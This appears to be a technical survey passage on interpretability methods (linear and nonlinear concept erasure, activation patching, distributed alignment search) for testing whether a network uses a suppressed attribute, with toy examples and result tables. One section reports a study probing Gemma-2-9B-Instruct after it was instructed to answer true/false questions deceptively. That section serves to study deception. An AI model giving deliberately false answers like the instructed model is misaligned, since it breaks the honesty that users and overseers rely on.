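Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, which makes the average activations equal across values of the attribute while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. They prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without regularization, because every projection that removes the same directions gives the same predictions. It can matter in amnesic probing, where the readout stays frozen.

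In the two-unit example, the original output's covariance with the label is 1. LEACE lowers it to 0.64, and SPLICE restores it to 1 by changing the output to 1.56a − 0.94b. This also increases the dependence on b, because the whole output is larger. SPLICE can limit the loss of task information, but it doesn't prevent the false alarm if the fitting data are correlated.

### A missed detection

Linear erasure can also leave the attribute in a form that the readout uses. In the earlier example with units u and v, where a linear probe could only guess, both averages are (0, 0), so δ is zero and neither mean projection nor LEACE changes anything. A readout with two ReLU units could still depend entirely on the attribute, but amnesic probing with either method would make it look as if the readout doesn't use it.

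Fel and colleagues got a similar result when they trained DINOv2 with LEACE applied at block 9. A refitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and the background was linearly readable again within two layers. With INLP and simple projection, the original direction fell to chance while a nonlinear probe again stayed high. Someone who tested only linear probes at block 9 would have concluded that the background was nearly gone.

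This network was trained with LEACE in place, so training may have strengthened the nonlinear encoding. But frozen networks have the same problem. In the face experiments by He and colleagues, nonlinear probes on new images still had average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903 after LEACE. When several nonlinear layers follow linear erasure, an unchanged output is therefore much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute.

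### Erasing nonlinear traces

Quadratic erasure methods match how the groups vary as well as their averages. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that all the quadratic methods it tested backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder for a network to learn.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove nonlinear traces without producing unnatural activations. Their strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes two directions along which the groups' variances differ most. It then repeats these steps:

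1. Train a nonlinear probe for the attribute on the current activations.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary.
4. Shrink the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it only a small distance compared with the spacing between its neighbours.

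To save time, the method retrains the probe only every eight rounds. The third and fourth steps matter when the readout is frozen, because it may respond unpredictably to activations unlike those it normally receives. Avitan and colleagues tested their methods in 119 settings with text and images. With the same limits on damage to other information, MANCE++ removed more of the attribute than Obliviator, the strongest earlier method they tested.

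They also point out that Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues designed to defeat nonlinear probes, can produce an output with a different number of dimensions from the original activation. Such an output can't go back into the network. Obliviator may still suit a developer who wants to share representations, but amnesic probing needs an output that fits the original readout.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a projection designed to match the groups' whole distributions. The fewer dimensions it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover, and in some configurations probes fell to near-random accuracy. The standard version erased strong linear signals poorly unless it kept few dimensions, while a cascaded version erased more. Keeping few dimensions can also damage other information, so LEOPARD needs the same random-direction control as INLP.

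The autoencoder method by Simai and colleagues can also convert an activation from one attribute value to another without further training. With conversion, researchers don't have to decide what an activation with no gender, for example, should look like.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could store the attribute in a form as hard to read as encrypted text. Success with the newer methods therefore shows only that the attribute is hidden from the probes researchers have tried.

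Correlated data are also a problem for nonlinear erasure. He and colleagues prove that if activations are fully independent of the attribute but still carry information about a label correlated with it, they must depend on the attribute among examples with the same label. Balanced fitting data are therefore just as important for these methods.

### Checks before trusting an erasure

Before using an erasure to test a suppressed model, a researcher can check it on the same layer in five ways.

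1. **Probe new examples.** Fit linear and nonlinear probes to the erased activations, test them on examples that played no part in fitting the erasure, and score them within each task label. A linear probe at chance on LEACE's own fitting data is no evidence, because the method guarantees that result.

2. **Probe later layers.** Run the erased activations through the rest of the network and fit new probes there.

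3. **Erase from a readout that doesn't use the attribute.** Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier. One way to build one is to train a new readout on balanced data, then confirm on inputs that differ only in the attribute, where these exist, that its output stays the same. The erasure should barely change its scores. Accuracy alone is too coarse, as the two-unit example shows.

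4. **Erase from a readout that does use the attribute.** Train another readout, with the same architecture as the real one, to predict the attribute itself. If it still works after the erasure without retraining, the erasure has missed information that this kind of readout can use.

5. **Repeat the test with another method.** Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest starting with mean projection, which is cheaper, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. If the two methods disagree, the larger effect may come from damage to other information, as it probably did with SAL in LLaMA. Outliers are another possible cause, so it is worth fitting both methods again without the most extreme activations.

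## Swapping the attribute inside the network

Erasing an attribute tests whether the output depends on having information about it. Swapping replaces the attribute's value in the activation with another, such as a water background instead of land, and tests whether the output depends on the particular value. A developer who suppresses the background usually cares more about the swapping test, because every bird in a photograph has some background.

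The two tests can give different results. In the earlier two-unit network, where x₁ encodes the type of bird and x₂ the background, suppose the score is x₁ + 4x₂(1 − x₂). The second term is zero on both land (x₂ = 0) and water (x₂ = 1), so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. LEACE, fitted to balanced data, sets x₂ to its average of 0.5, where the second term is 1. This raises every score by 1, as if the network used the background.

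Swapped activations are also usually more natural than erased ones. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) note in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that English has "boy" and "boys" but no form of the noun that is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence would produce an activation with grammatical number erased.

A swap can produce an activation that no normal input would produce. Suppose the activations from normal inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured such departures for three common intervention methods, including one that swaps learned directions. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation,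 and pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave inactive.

### Patching between matched inputs

The object-counting results come from activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains this method to non-experts, describes it as three forward passes on two inputs. For Waterbirds, the first pass runs the network on a bird over water (the source) and stores the activation at one layer. The second runs it on the same bird over land (the base). The third repeats the base run with the stored activation in place of the original. If the answer moves toward the source's answer, the readout uses some difference between the two activations. That difference must come from the background, because the bird is the same in both.

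Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for aligned inputs of equal length, patching a layer's entire output has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Patching the whole last layer therefore gives no more information than comparing the network's answers for the two images. Patching only part of a layer is informative because it shows which part matters. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, for example, patching at successive points in the computation traced the prediction to the second attention step.

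Some attributes, such as the race of a tweet's author, have no pairs of inputs that differ only in that attribute. Patching a whole activation would then also transfer the topic and wording, so the researcher has to swap a smaller part of it.

### Swapping one coordinate

Let v be a direction of length 1 that encodes the attribute, h_b the base's activation and h_s the source's. The swap replaces only the base's coordinate along v:

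h̃ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

The swap changes only the hidden state's component along v. If the readout is linear with weights w, the score changes by (w · v) × (v · h_s − v · h_b). This change is zero if the readout has no weight along v or if the two inputs have the same coordinate along v.

In the two-unit network, v is (0, 1). The base has activation (0.9, 0), and the source, a different bird on water, has activation (0.2, 1). The swapped activation is (0.9, 1), which combines the base's bird with the source's background.

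If the readout outputs x₁, the score stays at 0.9, so this readout doesn't use the background. If it outputs x₁ + x₂, the score rises from 0.9 to 1.9. Because a swap moves x₂ all the way from one natural value to the other, it also reveals the steep step that the gradient didn't show.

### Learning what to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions instead of taking them from a probe or from group averages. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the method works like this:

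1. Write down the output that each base input should produce if it had the source's attribute value.
2. Multiply both activations by a matrix R, which re-expresses them in new coordinates.
3. Replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
4. Convert the result back and run the readout on it.
5. Adjust R to make the output from step 1 more likely, keeping the network frozen.

In symbols:

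h̃ = R⁻¹((I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s)

D keeps the k swapped coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I leaves its input unchanged. When R is a rotation and k = 1, this is the coordinate swap with a learned v. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the swap produces the expected output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search for k.

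The search can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in addition problems. On held-out problems, the swaps produced the exact expected answer only 1.6% of the time in one checkpoint and 12.5% in another. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the carry, because it might encode the carry elsewhere or in another form.

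### Changing the attribute and nothing else

A good intervention changes the attribute completely and leaves other properties alone. Canby and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. They tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". Each method had to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") while preserving that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

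They scored each method with separate probes, fitted to data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. For a swap, completeness is the probability the probe gives the new value. For erasure, it is highest when the probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities. Selectivity is highest when the probe's prediction for the other noun doesn't change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

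The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer. INLP and RLACE erase a linear subspace. AlterRep fits classifiers as INLP does, but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of removing their directions. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack adjust the activation within a fixed limit to make a nonlinear probe predict the new value.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
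|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Every method has a setting for its strength, and beyond some point a stronger intervention damages the other property more. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The erasure methods were the least reliable in almost every layer.

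The low completeness of erasure may come partly from the scoring. Suppose an erasure removes the subject's number entirely, and the scoring probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence. Its output no longer carries information about the number, but the completeness score is only 0.2 because the probabilities are far from equal. Canby and colleagues recognize that their probes were not fitted on erased activations, and they attribute the low completeness to erasure itself being unnatural. A probe refitted on erased activations would show whether the information was gone.

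Swapping can also change behaviour more than erasure can. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. If it relies on the subject's number, a perfect swap should make it choose the wrong form almost every time, while a perfect erasure should only make it guess. AlterRep reduced accuracy to nearly zero at most settings. But its selectivity of 0.72 means it also disturbed what the activation encoded about the other noun, so a changed answer may not be due to the intended attribute.

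### Directions that miss the effect or blame the wrong attribute

Swapping along a wrong direction can make a model that ignores the attribute appear to use it. In the earlier layer h = (a, b), the readout outputs the label a and ignores the attribute b. If a and b agree in 80% of examples, the difference-of-means direction is proportional to (0.6, 1). With base (1, 1) and source (1, −1), which differ only in b, swapping along this direction lowers the base's output from 1 to 0.12. If the source is (−1, −1), the output falls to −0.41 and the decision flips. With balanced data, the direction is (0, 1) and neither swap changes the output.

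The opposite mistake, missing an attribute the model uses, can happen when the direction comes from an unregularized probe, one fitted without a penalty on large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why in *Pretty Linear Liars*. When a regression probe reads activations along their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, its weight on each one is:

weight = c / (s² + λ/n)

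Here c is the covariance between the activation's coordinate and the attribute, s² is the coordinate's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a tiny chance covariance can give a huge weight to a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

For example, suppose a probe is fitted to 8,000 examples of an attribute with a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction that has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the attribute, so the probe gives it a weight of 0.5. An unused direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 will typically have a covariance of about 0.00001 with the attribute by chance. Dividing that by the direction's variance of 0.000001 gives a weight of about 11, so the probe points 87° away from the direction the network uses. The probe still predicts well, because the unused direction adds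 only about 0.01 to a typical prediction. But a swap along the probe's direction moves the used coordinate only 0.2% of the way to the source's value. A penalty of λ = 100 reduces the weight on the unused direction to 0.0009 and leaves the weight on the used direction at 0.49.

Emneby and colleagues found this problem in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes for the person's birth year, then swapped the probe's coordinate between people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person the new coordinate came from. The last two columns give the variance of the activations along each direction and its angle to the direction learned by DAS.

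| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error in the decade after the swap | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The error without any swap was also 13.7, so swapping along the unregularized probe's direction did not reduce it. This probe also predicted worse than the regularized one on new prompts, which would have been a warning. But in a small transformer trained on a synthetic sequence task, the unregularized probe predicted better even on held-out data, and swapping along its direction still had almost no effect on the output. Accuracy on new examples therefore does not guarantee that a probe's direction is suitable for a swap.

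The evidence comes from regression probes for continuous quantities in one language model and one toy network, whereas most probes for suppressed attributes are classifiers. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by its effect on the output, which won't work on a model that ignores the attribute, because no value of λ would have a real effect. The difference-of-means direction doesn't require choosing λ, and for a binary attribute it is the direction a regression probe approaches as λ grows. Its weakness is that a direction with very high variance can have a large covariance with the attribute by chance, which may be why the strongest penalties worked less well on Llama. Averaging over matched inputs removes much of this noise.

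A probe's direction can also combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these parts in a probe for whether a statement is true. They applied the probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrote each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

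They then deleted features and counted how often the answer changed. Deleting 16 features shared by both lists changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the deletions hadn't simply broken it.

The contrast between 27% and 6% overstates how well the method generalizes. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1%, so the probe was detecting something the model used. But close alignment with the probe was a poor predictor of a feature's effect on the answers.

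A swap that moves many features at once could also have little effect because the features' effects cancel out. Deleting the 96 highest-ranked shared features changed 31% of answers, but deleting all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way.

### Directions that create an effect

A swap can also change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

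Swapping along the direction halfway between these two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 3 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. This looks like a perfect transfer of the input, although neither unit carries the signal to the output in normal use. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected unit between the two inputs pushes the dormant unit away from zero.

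Successfully training a network to ignore an attribute creates similar conditions. Suppose the score is x₁, which encodes the type of bird, and the network ignores x₂, which encodes the background. The activations for the same bird on land and on water then differ only in x₂, say by 1. Swapping their components along (1, 1)/√2 raises both units by 0.5, so the score also rises by 0.5. Here x₁ is the dormant unit, because the background never changes it. Training DAS to make the answer follow the background would favor such a direction, so DAS could wrongly indicate that the network uses the background.

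Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The task was to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in one of the network's feed-forward layers. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the layer's whole activation increased the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of that layer's dimensions have no effect on later layers. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read and add to, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

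Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one, which gives the first objection some support. In their real examples, such a rotation would have to mix different components of the network, which they consider less plausible. Geiger, who helped devise DAS, is also a co-author of the published version of the original study (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

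Tanyel and Ayvaz make part of the dispute measurable by comparing each learned swap with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of swapping parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In six language models of up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect but the whole patch had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small.

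The training objective explains much of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole patch, rather than to make the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared. The difference-of-means direction, which involves no such training, also had an effect close to that of the whole patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't study attributes that a model ignores completely. Comparing effect sizes can't expose every illusion, because in the three-unit network the misleading swap has exactly the same effect as the whole patch.

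A developer who finds an effect when swapping along a suppressed attribute's direction should therefore also patch the whole activation between matched inputs. If that doesn't change the output, the readout doesn't respond when the attribute changes, even though it can respond to changes along that direction. A further check is to remove the part of the direction that the readout ignores and swap along what remains. In the bird example, (1, 0) remains, and swapping along it does nothing because the bird is the same in both inputs.

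Swaps also need a control for effects unrelated to the attribute, like the random-direction control for erasure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measures the effect of a random change of the same size at the same place. *LOCUS* (2026), which tests an image generator, instead patches from an image that differs in the wrong attribute. This still changed the colour in 5 of 24 pairs and the size in 10 of 22, while patching from an image that differed in the intended attribute changed that attribute in 77% to 96% of pairs. For a suppressed background, the equivalent control is to patch from an image of a different bird on the same background.

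### Reporting that nothing changed

Suppose swapping the background changes none of the model's decisions in 512 pairs. If the true rate of changed decisions is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no changes is (1 − p)⁵¹². This equals 5% when p is 0.0058, so the result rules out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. For n pairs without a change, the bound is about 3/n. A single change among the 512 pairs would raise the bound to about 0.9%.

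This bound holds only if the pairs are independent. If a researcher makes 512 pairs by combining 64 birds with eight sources each, and the result depends only on the bird, there are only 64 independent observations and the bound is 4.6%. The bound also applies only to the average rate across the kinds of input tested. If only 50 of the pairs show a rare species, the rate for that species could be as high as 5.8%.

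*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported effect as an average over a defined population of intervention tests. For a suppressed attribute, the definition should include the layer and position, the direction and the data used to find it, and how the researcher chose the pairs. As with erasure, the report should also give the average change in the score. It should include the result of the same test on a model trained without suppression, using a direction fitted to that model.

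Even a tight bound applies only to the place where the swap happened. In a transformer, the attribute can reach the output through other positions, or through connections that bypass the patched component. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, two words in a film review express the sentiment. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the model's answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

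Backup pathways can completely hide a model's use of an attribute. Suppose three parts of a network encode the background and the readout follows the majority. Swapping any one of them never changes the output, although the model depends entirely on the background. Under PatchLens's rule, an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere, which would be wrong here because each part encodes it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the measured effect of patching one component also depends on the states of the others. Swapping several components together can reveal this dependence. Comparing the model's answers on matched inputs tests all the pathways at once.

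Even then, the model may behave differently on untested inputs. It might use the background only when the bird is small or partly hidden, and a test on clear photographs would miss this. Joshi and colleagues likewise limit what an intervention can establish to the conditions tested. Adding more clear photographs would tighten the bound for clear photographs, but finding out what the model does when the bird is small or partly hidden requires testing it on such photographs.
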